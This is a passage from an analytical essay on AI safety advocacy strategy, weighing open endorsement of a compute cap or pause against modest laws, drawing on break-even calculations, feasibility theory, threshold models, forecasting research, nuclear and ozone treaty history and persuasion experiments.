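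Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher whom they accused of "the loudest silence", replied that he had never hidden his views. He pointed to his recent post on scaling policies, where he had granted that a global pause would reduce the risk further. A colleague of his argued that people can't look for the truth together once one side accuses the other of bad faith, because nobody can then take anyone's words at face value. The critic who raised the technical question disagreed that a stop was needed, and believed that well-designed scaling policies, if enforced by a regulator, could reduce the risk to below 5%.

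These are good replies to an accusation about motives, but they don't refute the weaker claim that listeners can draw a false conclusion from a speaker's silence even if the speaker didn't mean to mislead them. A pragmatist can accept this claim without admitting to a lie, and can correct the false impression with one sentence.

An animal advocate objected on different grounds, saying that in their experience social movements succeed by compromising and meeting people where they are. Someone answered that AI is a special case, since campaigners are asking others not to kill everyone, rather than just to be kind. The advocate replied that you can't tell from the size of the stakes which strategy works. Widespread agreement would be a reason to make an uncompromising request, but the advocate thought AI safety had much less of it than the climate movement. The advocate is surely right about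 the stakes, since a greater danger makes failure worse under either strategy.

In an exchange about treaties, the critic of Leahy and Gabe expected international coordination to be very hard. A commenter replied with the shortest argument for speaking openly, that "you definitely can't get it if you don't even try to communicate". The reply shows that some supporters should speak at some point, but not that all of them should speak now.

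### When opponents attack modest requests anyway

Pragmatists expect a modest bill to provoke less opposition. The ambitious camp replies that opponents call almost any rule extreme, and that holding back gains nothing if modest bills attract the same attacks as ambitious ones. Its example is California's SB 1047, a light bill about safety plans that the governor vetoed in 2024 after a fierce campaign against it.

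Nate Soares, MIRI's president, goes further in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025). He thinks a modest request can itself arouse suspicion. Someone who believed that AI might kill everyone would hardly ask for annual reports, so listeners sense something "fishy" and look for another motive, such as protecting large companies from new competitors. A friend who had helped draft SB 1047 drew the opposite lesson, that a slightly milder bill might have passed. Soares acknowledges that he and his friend could each fit the events to what they already believed.

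The best pragmatist reply is that some attacks work better than others. Opponents will exaggerate whatever the bill contains, but a sponsor can answer an exaggeration by reading out the text. If the sponsor has publicly supported a worldwide halt, opponents can quote the sponsor accurately. The suspicion that Soares describes also depends on the gap between the danger a speaker describes and what the speaker asks for, and the speaker can close that gap by explaining that reporting is only a first step.

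Soares says many people who understand the danger from AI are cowardly in what they say, not in their tone. He adds that people pick up social cues, so when a speaker seems ashamed of a worry, listeners learn to treat it as shameful. At a dinner with an elected official, he urged the other guests to say what they really thought. The boldest guest suggested that future AI might help Iran make nuclear material. The official replied that superintelligence might wipe out humanity and that the process could start within three years.

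He also reports how people responded to advance copies of his and Yudkowsky's blunt book on the subject. They approached about seven national security professionals, of whom five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. This evidence is narrower than he makes it sound, because most elected officials and most people who work in AI declined to comment, and the members of Congress who praised the book in private would not do so publicly. A person can also recommend a book about a danger without supporting its remedy. His friend said the endorsements had slightly changed their view of the Overton window, but added that success in 2025 doesn't show that the same candour would have worked in 2023.

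Gabriel Alfour's *The spectre haunting the AI safety community* (2026) describes how legislators responded to direct warnings about AI. Alfour, the Gabe of the 2023 post, designed a campaign for the advocacy group ControlAI, which briefs politicians about extinction and asks for binding rules on superintelligence. Experts had warned him that politicians would not be receptive. In little more than a year, the group briefed over 150 British lawmakers, and 112 of them supported its campaign. He concluded that persuasion was the easiest step and that most lawmakers had never heard of the problem.

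A critic counted only 35 of the 650 members of the House of Commons among the supporters. The other supporters sat in the House of Lords or in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish assemblies. The critic looked up five of the members and found that only one had spoken about superintelligence. Another commenter thought lawmakers would sign a vague statement much more readily than they would vote for a law that stopped someone making a great deal of money. Alfour answered that he was only disputing the claim that the subject lay outside the Overton window. His numbers are persuasive on that limited point, but they don't show whether the same lawmakers would vote for a strong measure, or whether the campaign made any modest measure harder to pass.

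### Conditional pauses

A conditional pause would let development continue until tests showed that a model had reached a set level of danger. The developer would then have to stop until it could show that the risk would not arise. Under one 2023 proposal, the test would measure whether a model can copy itself and keep running without human help. The developer would stop once the model could do, for instance, 80% of the necessary subtasks with 80% reliability.

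This measure is strong because it can stop development. But it doesn't require anyone to give up what they are already doing, and few people reject its principle that nobody should build a very dangerous system. Supporters add that a later pause would give safety researchers more capable models to study, and that clear evidence of danger would make governments willing to pause for longer.

Critics reply that nobody knows where the dangerous level lies. If it is just below superintelligence, crossing it once could be fatal. A developer that reaches it can also argue that stopping would achieve nothing while its rivals continue. Nuclear arms control talks between two states have taken years to start and another three or four years to produce a treaty, so a government that waits for the warning before negotiating a pause may be too late.

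The delay is a problem for people who want to postpone the law, but much less so for those who want to pass it now with a trigger in it. Supporters of such a conditional pause can endorse it fully today because the condition is written into the statute. This differs from a conditional endorsement, in which the speaker's own support depends on the condition. Pragmatists who want a law with a trigger would be clearer if they asked for that law instead of saying that they might favour a pause someday.

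Both kinds of condition are easily dropped when a statement is repeated. Campaigners choose "Pause AI" as a slogan partly because the public will remember only a few words. One commenter expected opponents to quote a speaker's support for a pause and omit the speaker's willingness to negotiate. A conditional endorsement will therefore protect a speaker fairly well in a technical report but less well in a hostile television advertisement.

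### Inside and outside groups

The other compromise is a division of labour in which inside groups work within companies and governments while outside groups pressure those institutions through protests and public campaigns. Advocates of this approach often take animal welfare as their model. The Good Food Institute, which promotes alternatives to conventional meat, welcomed an investment in cultivated meat by the meat producer Tyson Foods while another group, the Humane League, was campaigning against Tyson on social media. A company may prefer making a deal with the moderate group to fighting the radical one. Social scientists call it a positive radical flank effect when a movement's radical wing increases support for its moderates. Experiments have also tested for the opposite effect, in which the radical wing reduces that support.

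Levin wanted some groups to pursue small policy wins, "ideally while other groups also make clear cases" about the dangers and develop larger proposals. The disagreement is about whether officials distinguish between these groups. AI safety groups often share funders, friends and vocabulary, so a busy official may treat them all as one side. If so, the groups pursuing small wins suffer from the others' statements, however carefully they word their own.

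Sceptics of public campaigning think the combination works when the desired policy is simple, as with a ban on cages, but that AI safety needs detailed technical work that the public can't judge. Under public pressure, companies might put their effort into looking safe. This is a bigger problem for people who want carefully designed tests than for people who want a compute cap, which anyone can state in one sentence.

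Even a successful division of labour would not give Collman what he wanted, because if only outside groups say that a cap would be ideal, officials will keep believing that the respectable experts disagree. Inside groups would help considerably if they at least stopped calling strong measures absurd and answered honestly when asked. Leahy and Gabe complained that other safety advocates were making it harder to call for a stop.

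### A break-even calculation

A simple calculation shows where the two camps differ. The numbers are invented. Suppose a modest law is worth 1 unit and a strong measure is worth S units. An open endorsement cuts the modest law's chance of passing by 5 percentage points. The endorsement is worth making if

gain in the strong measure's chance > 5 ÷ S percentage points.

If the strong measure is worth 20, the endorsement has to raise its chance by more than 0.25 percentage points, compared with more than 2.5 if the measure is worth only 2. Two people can therefore agree on every political forecast and still disagree about whether to endorse the strong measure. Someone who thinks audits barely reduce the risk of extinction will choose a high S, while someone who thinks audits would catch most of the danger will choose a low one.

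No single speaker is likely to change a law's chances by 5 points, but the comparison comes out the same if one person's statement has a thousandth of the effect on both measures.

Other assumptions change the threshold, as follows:

| Assumption | Gain needed if the strong measure is worth 20 | Gain needed if it is worth 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting case: endorsement costs the modest law 5 points | 0.25 points | 2.5 points |
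| The modest law was likelier to pass, so endorsement costs it 8 points | 0.4 points | 4 points |
| Endorsement raises the modest law's chance by 2 points | None; it pays unless the strong measure loses over 0.1 points | None; it pays unless the strong measure loses over 1 point |
| Ratchet: passing the modest law adds 10 points to the strong measure's chance | 0.75 points | 3 points |
| Complacency: passing the modest law takes 5 points off the strong measure's chance | 0 points | 2.25 points |
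| Time is short: the modest law is worth only 0.4 | 0.1 points | 1 point |
| Time is short for both: the strong measure also loses three quarters of its value | 0.4 points | 4 points |

The 8-point case is based on the assumption that endorsement cuts the modest law's chance of passing by a tenth, which is 5 points if the chance was 50% and 8 points if it was 80%. Pragmatists therefore risk the most by endorsing just before a bill passes, and little when no bill has a chance. If a radical request makes the modest law look mild and helps it pass, the measures no longer conflict.

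The pragmatists' best reply to people who assign a huge value to strong measures is the ratchet, the idea that passing a modest law makes a strong measure more likely. If passing the modest law raises the strong measure's chance by 10 points, an endorsement that lowers the modest law's chance by 5 points also lowers the strong measure's chance by half a point. The endorsement has to make up that half point however large S, the value of the strong measure relative to the modest law, becomes. If modest laws instead make people complacent, passing one makes the strong measure less likely. When S is 20 and passing the modest law lowers the strong measure's chance by 5 points, the modest law does exactly as much harm as good, and the speaker has no reason to protect it.

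Short timelines favour open endorsement only if they reduce the value of a modest law more than that of the strong measure. A modest law gets much of its value from the later reforms it makes possible, so it is worth less if there is no time for them. Levin agreed that with only about three years left, one might as well take "a 2% shot" at the policy that would really work, though he thought even five years favoured small steps. But an inspectorate and a treaty also take years to set up. If the strong measure loses three quarters of its value because it would probably come too late, the threshold for endorsement ends up higher than it would be with more time.

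The people who care most about a compute cap, and so set S high, also have the most reason to worry about promoting it badly. A quarter of a percentage point is far too small for anyone to measure, and the endorsement might instead lower the strong measure's chance, for example by making the idea look ridiculous before a crisis makes it look sensible. With S at 20, a one-point drop would lose 0.2 units, four times the damage to the modest law.

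### Premises that evidence could test

Some of the disagreement is about values, such as whether misleading silence counts as lying. Much of the rest depends on claims about how people and institutions behave, and researchers could test these:

| Premise | Who relies on it | A possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Officials think less of an audit bill if its sponsor also supports a compute cap | Pragmatists | Show legislative staff the same bill with and without the sponsor's endorsement of a cap |
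| Small AI laws last and grow | Pragmatists | Track which reporting duties and offices governments later enlarge, freeze or abolish |
| People who work as moderates judge AI more accurately | Shlegeris | Compare dated forecasts by moderates and radicals |
| Listeners take silence about a cap to mean opposition | Leahy and Gabe | Ask people what they think a speaker believes after they read a statement that mentions only audits |
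| Many pragmatists privately favour a stop | Leahy and Gabe | Survey them anonymously |
| Influential people underestimate how many experts consider a stop ideal | Collman | Ask officials to guess the share, and compare their guesses with a survey of experts |
| Opponents attack modest bills just as hard when the sponsors have never endorsed anything stronger | The ambitious camp | Compare the campaigns against bills whose sponsors have and have not done so |
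| Audiences remember the condition in a conditional endorsement | Supporters of the middle positions | Test recall after people see the full statement, a news summary or an opponent's advertisement |
| Officials distinguish inside groups from outside groups | Supporters of a division of labour | Ask staff to rate an inside group after they read about a radical group's protest |

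## Whether political feasibility can be predicted

A pragmatist who says governments will never accept a compute cap is making a forecast. The commenter on *AI #35* argued that no one can be confident in such a forecast, because governments have faced too few technologies that might end humanity.

If governments had tried twice to control such a technology and failed both times, a third attempt might still have good odds. Even if each attempt had a 78% chance of success, two failures in a row would happen about one time in twenty. Thirty failures in a row would be about as unlikely if each attempt had a 10% chance of success, so after that many it would be hard to believe the chance was higher than 10%.

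The argument therefore depends on which cases count as similar. If a similar case must involve a technology that threatens human survival, nuclear weapons are the only clear precedent. A pragmatist can instead count every attempt to make rival powers give up something valuable under inspection, a longer list that includes many failures. Both choices are defensible, because the danger from AI may be new, but the people voting on a cap would be ordinary politicians facing the usual pressures from elections, rivals and lobbyists.

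### Impossible, or unlikely if tried

"Infeasible" can mean that something cannot happen or that it probably won't. In *Political Feasibility*, Gilabert and Lawford-Smith (2012) proposed a test for each meaning. Under their yes-or-no test, an outcome is infeasible if bringing it about would break a hard constraint, such as a law of logic or physics, which nobody can ever get around. Their comparative test ranks outcomes by how likely the people concerned would be to achieve them if they tried. Soft constraints, such as political institutions and economic interests, make success less likely but do not rule it out, and they can change.

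A compute cap breaks no hard constraint, so it is not impossible. Most pragmatists who call it infeasible mean that its odds are poor, but the odds depend on whether they assume that anyone tries. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 5% chance that the United States and China both try seriously for a cap within ten years, and a 40% chance that they succeed if they do. Someone using the comparative test, which assumes an attempt, would call the cap 40% feasible. Someone else could accept the same two estimates and give the cap a 2% chance of happening. Open endorsement would probably mostly affect the chance that the two countries try.

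In *Feasibility Four Ways*, Hamlin (2017) thought this account plausible but said that the hard questions are what counts as a "constraint" and what counts as "trying". Philosophers added the condition about trying so that an action wouldn't count as infeasible just because the person who could do it doesn't want to. That makes sense for someone who could easily repay a debt. But unwillingness is often the main obstacle to a treaty, and a government is made up of many people. An American president might try hard for a treaty and still fail to get the two-thirds vote needed in the Senate. It is unclear whether the United States would then have tried and failed, or not tried.

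Hamlin also distinguishes what is feasible in principle from what is feasible with present knowledge. Space flight was always physically possible, but in the early twentieth century nobody knew how to do it. Remote verification of a compute cap is in a similar position today. He points out that an attractive goal that is out of reach today can still guide research, as when doctors look for a vaccine against a disease they cannot yet eradicate. Someone could therefore call a remotely verified cap infeasible today and still endorse it as a reason to fund verification research.

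He also points out that two actions can each be feasible without being feasible together. A legislature might have time for an audit law or a compute cap, but not both. This is a more precise version of the pragmatists' worry, and the small number of precedents is no reason to dismiss it.

### Why support can appear suddenly

Even if a compute cap has little visible support, its supporters can hope that support will grow quickly. The standard explanation of such sudden change comes from the sociologist Mark Granovetter's *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), which defines a person's threshold for joining a riot as the proportion of the group they would have to see join first. Radicals have lower thresholds than cautious people, and someone with a threshold of zero will start a riot alone.

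The same reasoning works for endorsements. Imagine ten legislators who would each endorse a compute cap once a certain number of others had. Their thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9. The legislator with a threshold of 0 endorses first, and the one with a threshold of 1 follows. That makes two endorsements, so the next legislator joins, and eventually all ten have endorsed.

If the second legislator's threshold is 2 instead of 1, the first still endorses but nobody follows, even though the average threshold has risen only from 4.5 to 4.6. The table adds two cases in which a respected outsider also endorses the cap and the legislators count that endorsement.

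| Thresholds | Outside endorsement? | What happens | Legislators who endorse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | No | Each endorsement brings in the next | 10 |
| 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | No | The first endorses and nobody follows | 1 |
| 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | Yes | The outsider and the first legislator make two, so the rest follow | 10 |
| 0, 9, 9, 9, 9, 9, 9, 9, 9, 9 | Yes | Two endorsements are far too few for the others | 1 |

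Without the outsider, someone counting endorsements would see exactly one in each of the last two groups and might reasonably call the cap hopeless in both. But an endorsement from one respected person would lead everyone in one group to support the cap and change nothing in the other.

The example also shows how conditional endorsements can help. In the stalled group, two legislators are each waiting for two others to endorse. If both announce "I will endorse this if two colleagues do", they learn that they and the first legislator already make three, so they can go ahead together. A private preference or a vague promise of support when the time is right can't have this effect.

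Granovetter's legislators follow their thresholds exactly, which real people do not. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, gave each person a probability of acting that rises smoothly as others join:

probability of acting = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(m × (T − L)))

T is the person's threshold and L is the share of the group already acting, both in per cent. The number m sets how closely people stick to their thresholds. In the less random of the two main settings, m is 0.2. At that value, one of the ten legislators who is one colleague short of their threshold would still endorse about 12% of the time at each step. People can also withdraw after acting.

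With this small amount of randomness, most of the unpredictability disappeared, because someone eventually fills the gap by acting early. The effect was stronger in larger groups. This weakens the argument from threshold models that nobody can predict politics, since in this version a group that strongly favours something will usually do it. A forecaster still has to know how strongly the members favour it, which they often hide.

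Hidden opinions are the subject of Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, which tries to explain why revolutions surprise almost everyone. In his model, a person gains socially by siding with a popular camp but pays a psychological price for professing something they don't believe. The person openly supports change when

F(S) + N(x) > f(1 − S) + N(1 − x).

Here S is the share of others, weighted by influence, whom the person expects to support change, and x is how much the person privately wants change, from 0 to 1. F is the social reward for backing change, f is the social reward for backing the government, and N is the satisfaction of speaking honestly. As S grows, the left side rises and the right side falls. Someone who keeps quiet when they expect 10% support may therefore speak out when they expect 30%, even if their opinion of the government hasn't changed.

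Kuran's main example is Iran. In September 1977, sixteen months before the Shah fled, the CIA judged his position very secure. Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution from exile, told close associates in the spring of 1978 that the Shah would survive. Afterwards, historians found plenty of causes, and the outcome looked inevitable. Kuran argues that this is because the revolution exposes hidden grievances.

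Officials who favor a compute cap have much less to fear than Iranians did under the Shah, so they probably hide their opinions less. Kuran also chose revolutions that surprised people, so his cases don't show how often a quiet population is content. People can overstate their support, too. A lawmaker may sign a popular statement against superintelligence while privately hoping that it never becomes a bill. Public silence is therefore poor evidence that officials oppose a cap, but it is not evidence that they secretly want one. Pragmatists who judge feasibility by what other experts say in public may be misled, because some of those experts are pragmatists who endorse only what they think is feasible.

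### How well experts forecast politics

The psychologist Philip Tetlock ran the best-known tests of political forecasting. In the largest, he collected some 28,000 predictions from about 280 economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists. *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* (Gardner and Tetlock, 2011) reports that the average expert did slightly better than random guessing and slightly worse than a simple rule of always predicting more of the same.

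Experts in the group who relied on one big idea were more likely to call things "certain" or "impossible", and they did worse than chance. Those who used many sources and doubted themselves did somewhat better than chance, and sometimes beat the simple rule. This is a reason to distrust both an adviser who says a cap could never pass and a campaigner who is sure that candour will widen the Overton window.

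Critics of experts often overstate these results, as Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) complain in a later paper on long-range forecasts. The experts did struggle to beat base rates (how often similar events happened in the past) when they forecast policy changes. But the study covered mainly the next one to five years, so it could not show that longer forecasts are useless. The later paper scores a smaller set of predictions, made in 1988 and 1997, about which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers and which borders would change over the next 5, 10 and 25 years.

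Specialists forecast better than generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* reports how often forecasters rated a change that happened as more likely than one that did not. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect forecaster 1. On nuclear weapons 25 years ahead, specialists scored 0.97 and generalists 0.89. On borders only five years ahead, the score was 0.86.

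These numbers are impressive, but the questions were fairly easy. Tetlock and his co-workers deliberately asked about things that change slowly, and it took little expertise to see that Pakistan was more likely than Iceland to build a nuclear bomb. They also list small samples, crude measures of expertise and rushed forecasters among the study's faults. One explanation in *Prediction in international relations is hard sometimes*, a commentary on the study, is that expertise helped with nuclear weapons because the subject is technical. If so, specialists should be better at judging whether inspectors could enforce a compute cap than whether a legislature would vote for one.

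Later forecasting tournaments don't fill this gap. An American intelligence research agency ran the best-known one from 2011 to 2015. Most of the questions were about events between a month and a year away, according to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*. A compute cap is a policy change that is probably years away and has no close precedent, so predicting one involves most of the conditions under which experts have done badly or haven't been tested.

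The simple rule that narrowly beat the average expert, "more of the same", would predict no cap every year. It would be right every year until the year in which governments adopted one. Small yearly chances also add up. Tetlock and colleagues give the formula for the chance that an event happens at least once in T years, if its chance in each year is f:

chance over T years = 1 − (1 − f)^T

If a cap has a 2% chance of being adopted each year, it has a 10% chance of being adopted within five years and an 18% chance within ten. At 5% a year, the figures are 23% and 40%. The formula assumes that the yearly chance stays the same and that the years are independent, assumptions that rarely hold in politics. Still, someone who correctly predicts that a cap won't be adopted this year cannot conclude that it won't be adopted this decade. People tend to underestimate how quickly such chances accumulate.

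Forecasts about AI policy have already been wrong in both directions. In September 2024 Belfield called frontier AI regulation "now government policy" in the United States, China, the EU and the UK. He expected the new structures to create pressure to close loopholes and harmonise standards. Four months later President Trump revoked the US executive order that the reporting rules depended on. The experts who warned ControlAI that British politicians would not be receptive were too pessimistic, at least about signatures. None of these people gave a probability, so nobody can score their forecasts properly. We also can't judge the average forecaster from two misses, but they should make both camps less confident.

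### Nuclear control after 1946

Nuclear weapons are the closest precedent, and governments discussed strong measures from the start. In January 1946 the UN General Assembly's first resolution set up a commission to propose ways of controlling atomic energy and eliminating atomic weapons. A group working under the American officials Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal then proposed that an international authority own or run the most dangerous parts of the industry, from uranium mines to the plants that make bomb material.

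Bernard Baruch, the financier who represented the United States on the commission, presented a tougher version on 14 June. The authority would control every activity that could lead to a weapon and inspect the rest. Countries that broke the rules would face punishment, and no great power could use its UN Security Council veto to protect them. Once the system was working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had.

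Acheson thought that the provisions on punishment and the veto would rule out Soviet agreement. Five days after Baruch spoke, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, in which countries would ban and destroy atomic weapons first and agree on controls afterwards. Each side wanted the other to take the first risk. In December the commission approved Baruch's approach by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the Security Council never adopted the plan. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949. Three weeks later, the CIA's analysts had not yet learned of the test and still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for a first Soviet bomb.

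President Eisenhower made a much smaller proposal in his "Atoms for Peace" speech of December 1953. He asked countries to contribute nuclear material to an international agency, which would make it available for peaceful uses such as medicine and electricity. No country would have to give up weapons. The Soviet Union was unenthusiastic at first but joined the negotiations in 1955, and the IAEA began in July 1957, less than four years after Eisenhower's speech and eleven years after Baruch's.

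At first, the new agency could inspect only material and equipment that it had supplied or that countries chose to place under its supervision. Its first detailed rules, in 1961, covered only small reactors. It extended them to large reactors in 1964 and to plants that separate plutonium from used fuel in 1966. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, went much further and obliged members without nuclear weapons to accept inspection of all their nuclear material. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme alongside its declared sites. In 1997 the agency's board approved a model agreement that gave inspectors wider access, including to undeclared sites, in countries that accepted it.

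Anyone who called the Baruch Plan infeasible in 1946 has been right so far, because no international body has ever owned the world's dangerous nuclear plants. But a stronger prediction, that sovereign states would never let foreign inspectors into their nuclear plants, would have been proved wrong within about two decades. Pessimism about the spread of weapons also went too far. In March 1963 President Kennedy said he feared that, without success in arms control, there might be fifteen or twenty nuclear powers by 1975. By 1975 six countries had tested a nuclear device, and Israel was widely believed to have weapons as well.

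Pragmatists can reasonably cite this history in their favor. The strong request failed, a modest one passed, and the agency's powers then grew as Levin's ratchet would predict. But the growth was slow. When the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect, nearly 24 years after Baruch's speech, five countries had nuclear weapons instead of one. The spread of peaceful technology also helped some countries towards a bomb. India made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. If there are only a few years to regulate AI, powers that grow this slowly will come too late.

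The case is harder for the ambitious camp to use. Baruch's openness did not prevent the more modest IAEA from forming later, and it put international control on the record as an official American aim. But nobody can show that it made the IAEA more likely. His proposal may have failed partly because of how he asked, since Acheson and Lilienthal's version did not attack the veto. More probably, Stalin would have refused either version, since he had ordered a crash programme in August 1945 to build a bomb.

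### The ozone treaty

Efforts to protect the ozone layer moved much faster. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases common in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, but other large producers did much less.

When governments met in Vienna in March 1985, they could not agree on any international limit on CFCs. The United States, Canada and several other countries wanted to restrict their use in spray cans, while the European Community preferred to cap production capacity, which would have let its companies keep producing at existing levels. The resulting Vienna Convention committed its members to little beyond research and cooperation. A careful observer that spring would have thought a worldwide ban on CFCs very unlikely.

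Two months later British scientists reported a large seasonal hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. By the end of 1986 the American government was openly asking for a freeze followed by cuts of about 95%. European negotiators wanted far less. The Montreal Protocol, which 24 countries signed in September 1987, was a compromise. Its members tightened it twice in the next five years.

| Agreement | What it required of developed countries for the main CFCs |
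|---|---|
| Vienna, 1985 | No limit |
| Montreal, 1987 | Halve production and consumption by the end of the 1990s |
| London, 1990 | End them by 2000 |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | End them by 1996 |

Developing countries had longer to comply, and from 1990 a fund helped them pay for it. The treaty was also fairly easy to tighten. Expert panels reviewed the evidence at least every four years, and a large enough majority of countries could speed up cuts in gases already listed without every country having to ratify the decision. Al Ramiah and colleagues want an expert panel to revise a compute cap in a similar way.

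Both camps can cite this case. The American government openly asked for a near-total cut, accepted a cut of half, and got a complete phase-out soon afterwards. Asking for a strong measure did not stop it from agreeing to a weaker one, and the weaker one led to more. This is evidence against the idea that negotiators must choose between saying openly what they want and accepting small steps.

But the comparison with AI is weak in other respects. Few companies made CFCs, and they could sell substitutes, so a ban on CFCs didn't mean a ban on refrigerators. In March 1988, soon after a scientific panel reported ozone losses well beyond Antarctica, DuPont, the largest producer, announced that it would stop making CFCs. A compute cap would stop AI companies from making their most valuable product, and there is no substitute for them to sell. No country expected to gain a military advantage by secretly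 making more CFCs. Ozone loss was a grave danger to health and crops, but hardly anyone treated it as a threat to human survival, so it isn't strictly one of the cases the small-sample argument covers.

### What a small sample can support

People usually choose these two examples because they know how they ended. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* describes the same habit in arguments about forecasting, where believers in long-range forecasts list a few that came true and sceptics list a few that failed badly. A fair test would start with all the strong international measures that governments seriously proposed and track what happened to each.

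Climate change shows how much the choice of historical examples matters. Negotiators copied the design of the ozone treaties, with a general convention in 1992 and binding limits in the Kyoto Protocol of 1997. The United States never ratified Kyoto, Canada withdrew, and world emissions kept rising. Anyone who had learned from Montreal that a weak convention soon leads to strict limits would have been badly wrong. Someone who reasoned the same way from Kyoto and the Baruch Plan, instead of Montreal and the IAEA, would conclude that strong measures fail.

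Low base rates therefore still count, even though no past case matches AI closely. When someone knows little about a particular proposal, the success rate of roughly similar ones is the natural starting point, and Tetlock's experts would have done slightly better if they had relied on it more. The lack of close precedents makes a low estimate less certain, but doesn't make it a high one. A cap that both the United States and China would have to accept should start with a low estimate.

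Uncertainty about how governments will react also includes the possibility that they will react badly. In the example of the ten legislators, a small change in one person's threshold made the difference between ten endorsements and one. A clumsy campaign could cause that change by making the first endorser look like a crank.

The small-sample argument refutes the flat claim that a compute cap will never happen, and speakers should stop saying that. A pragmatist can still say, "I think the chance is about 3% in the next ten years, and I could easily be wrong." A speaker loses little by putting it this way and can still add whether they would want the cap.

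### How political will might change

Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was writing in a personal capacity, took up the same problem in a 2026 essay on slowing AI development for safety. He thinks serious restraint is unlikely, especially between countries. But he also thinks people anchor too much on the current political climate and forget how much the world may change as AI becomes more powerful.

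He expects political will to grow because it will become less reasonable to deny that AI can transform the world, direct evidence of particular dangers will accumulate, and AI will affect more people's daily lives. He also thinks AI may provide better tools for monitoring an agreement. He thinks it fairly likely, though by no means certain, that countries will pass domestic rules with real force, and he is unsure whether these would be enough. His reasons are plausible, but some could also weaken political will. As AI becomes more valuable, companies will have more money to spend on lobbying, and governments will be more afraid of falling behind.

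To show that people can make enormous efforts when they must, he repeats Yudkowsky and Soares's comparison with the Second World War, in which the Allies mobilised 60 to 80 million people. The comparison is good evidence that people can make such efforts, but weaker evidence that they can agree on treaties. The Allies had a visible enemy, whereas a compute cap would require rivals to trust each other without one. The wartime alliance did include the Soviet Union, but it was already falling apart when Baruch presented his plan.

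His most useful argument is that forecasts about cooperation can be self-fulfilling. Suppose your country and a rival are each deciding whether to race to build superintelligence. The chance of human extinction is 50% if your country builds it first, 60% if the rival does, and 10% if neither races. If you expect the rival to race, you do better to race too, since 50% is less than 60%. If you expect the rival to hold back, racing raises the risk from 10% to 50%, so you would probably rather hold back as well. If all the advisers in both countries tell their governments that the other side will never cooperate, both governments will race, and the advisers will seem to have been right.

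Carlsmith's numbers are illustrations, not estimates, and he admits that the argument fails if one government doesn't believe in the danger, because it will rush whatever the other does. If both governments believe in it, people could change what each government expects of the other by saying publicly that a cap would be good and that their own country would accept one if the other did. This is a stronger reason for conditional endorsement than the lack of precedents, because it explains how speaking could help. It applies mainly to people whom the other government takes seriously.

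Political will would not remove every obstacle. Carlsmith wants an agreement that lets development continue once it is safe enough. To approve a new system, an international body would have to study its developer's most sensitive methods, and the United States would assume that anything Chinese staff saw would reach Beijing. A complete halt would avoid this problem, but he thinks governments are less likely to accept a plan that never lets development resume. He also warns that badly judged attempts at restraint could cause backlash or polarisation without making anyone safer.

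His own recommendation is to "build the brakes", so that governments can slow AI development if the evidence of danger becomes stronger. Pragmatists already support much of that work, such as better ways to track chips and verify what data centres are doing. It also gives advocates something to ask for while the odds of a cap are unknown. They would still need to say what the brakes are for, since a legislature that has heard only about transparency may build a registry that nobody could use to enforce a limit.

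## Experiments on large requests, radical wings and politicians' statements

Pragmatists predict that people who hear an advocate endorse a compute cap will become less willing to support audits. The ambitious camp often predicts the opposite, because an audit requirement looks mild beside a cap. Researchers can test such predictions by randomly assigning people to hear different messages, so that a clear difference between the groups afterwards is probably due to the message. Very few of these experiments concern AI, but psychologists and political scientists have studied similar questions for fifty years.

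### Asking for more first

In *Reciprocal concessions procedure for inducing compliance* (1975), Cialdini, Vincent and colleagues asked university students to chaperone a group of juvenile delinquents on a two-hour trip to the zoo, and 17% agreed. The researchers first asked other students to do two hours of unpaid counselling every week for at least two years. All of them refused, but half agreed when then asked to chaperone the zoo trip. Psychologists call this the door-in-the-face technique.

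Other parts of the study are less encouraging for anyone who wants to open with a compute cap. One group of students heard about both tasks and could choose either, and only 25% agreed to the zoo trip. Knowing about the larger task had much less effect than refusing it. In a second experiment, one person made the large request and a different person made the small one. Only 11% agreed to the small request, compared with 56% when the same person made both requests and 32% when nobody made the large one. With about twenty students in each group, the drop from 32% to 11% may be due to chance, but there was no sign that someone else's large request helped.

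Cialdini and his co-workers explained this by reciprocity. When someone makes a concession by settling for less, people feel they should make one in return. Genschow, Westfal and colleagues repeated the experiment in Germany 45 years later and found similar rates of agreement (*Does social psychology persist over half a century*, 2021). Their further analyses also supported the reciprocity explanation, according to their article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, *Do social psychology findings persist over time*.

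The effect is real, but open endorsement mostly doesn't meet its conditions. Someone who says "A compute cap would be best, and I also support audits" has not given anything up. To make a concession, the speaker would have to ask for the cap, accept a refusal and settle for audits. If outside groups ask for the cap and inside groups ask for audits, the situation resembles the experiment with two requesters, where the technique failed. The outside groups' demand could still help by making audits look mild, but that is a different mechanism and needs separate evidence.

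A legislative proposal also differs from a request between two people. The student decides alone, within a minute and without being lobbied, while a legislator has weeks to think and hears from party leaders, donors and companies. Legislators negotiate for a living, so they know that people start by asking for more than they expect to get, and they probably feel little guilt about refusing. Opponents can also use the large request against the small one by arguing that audits are the first step to a cap.

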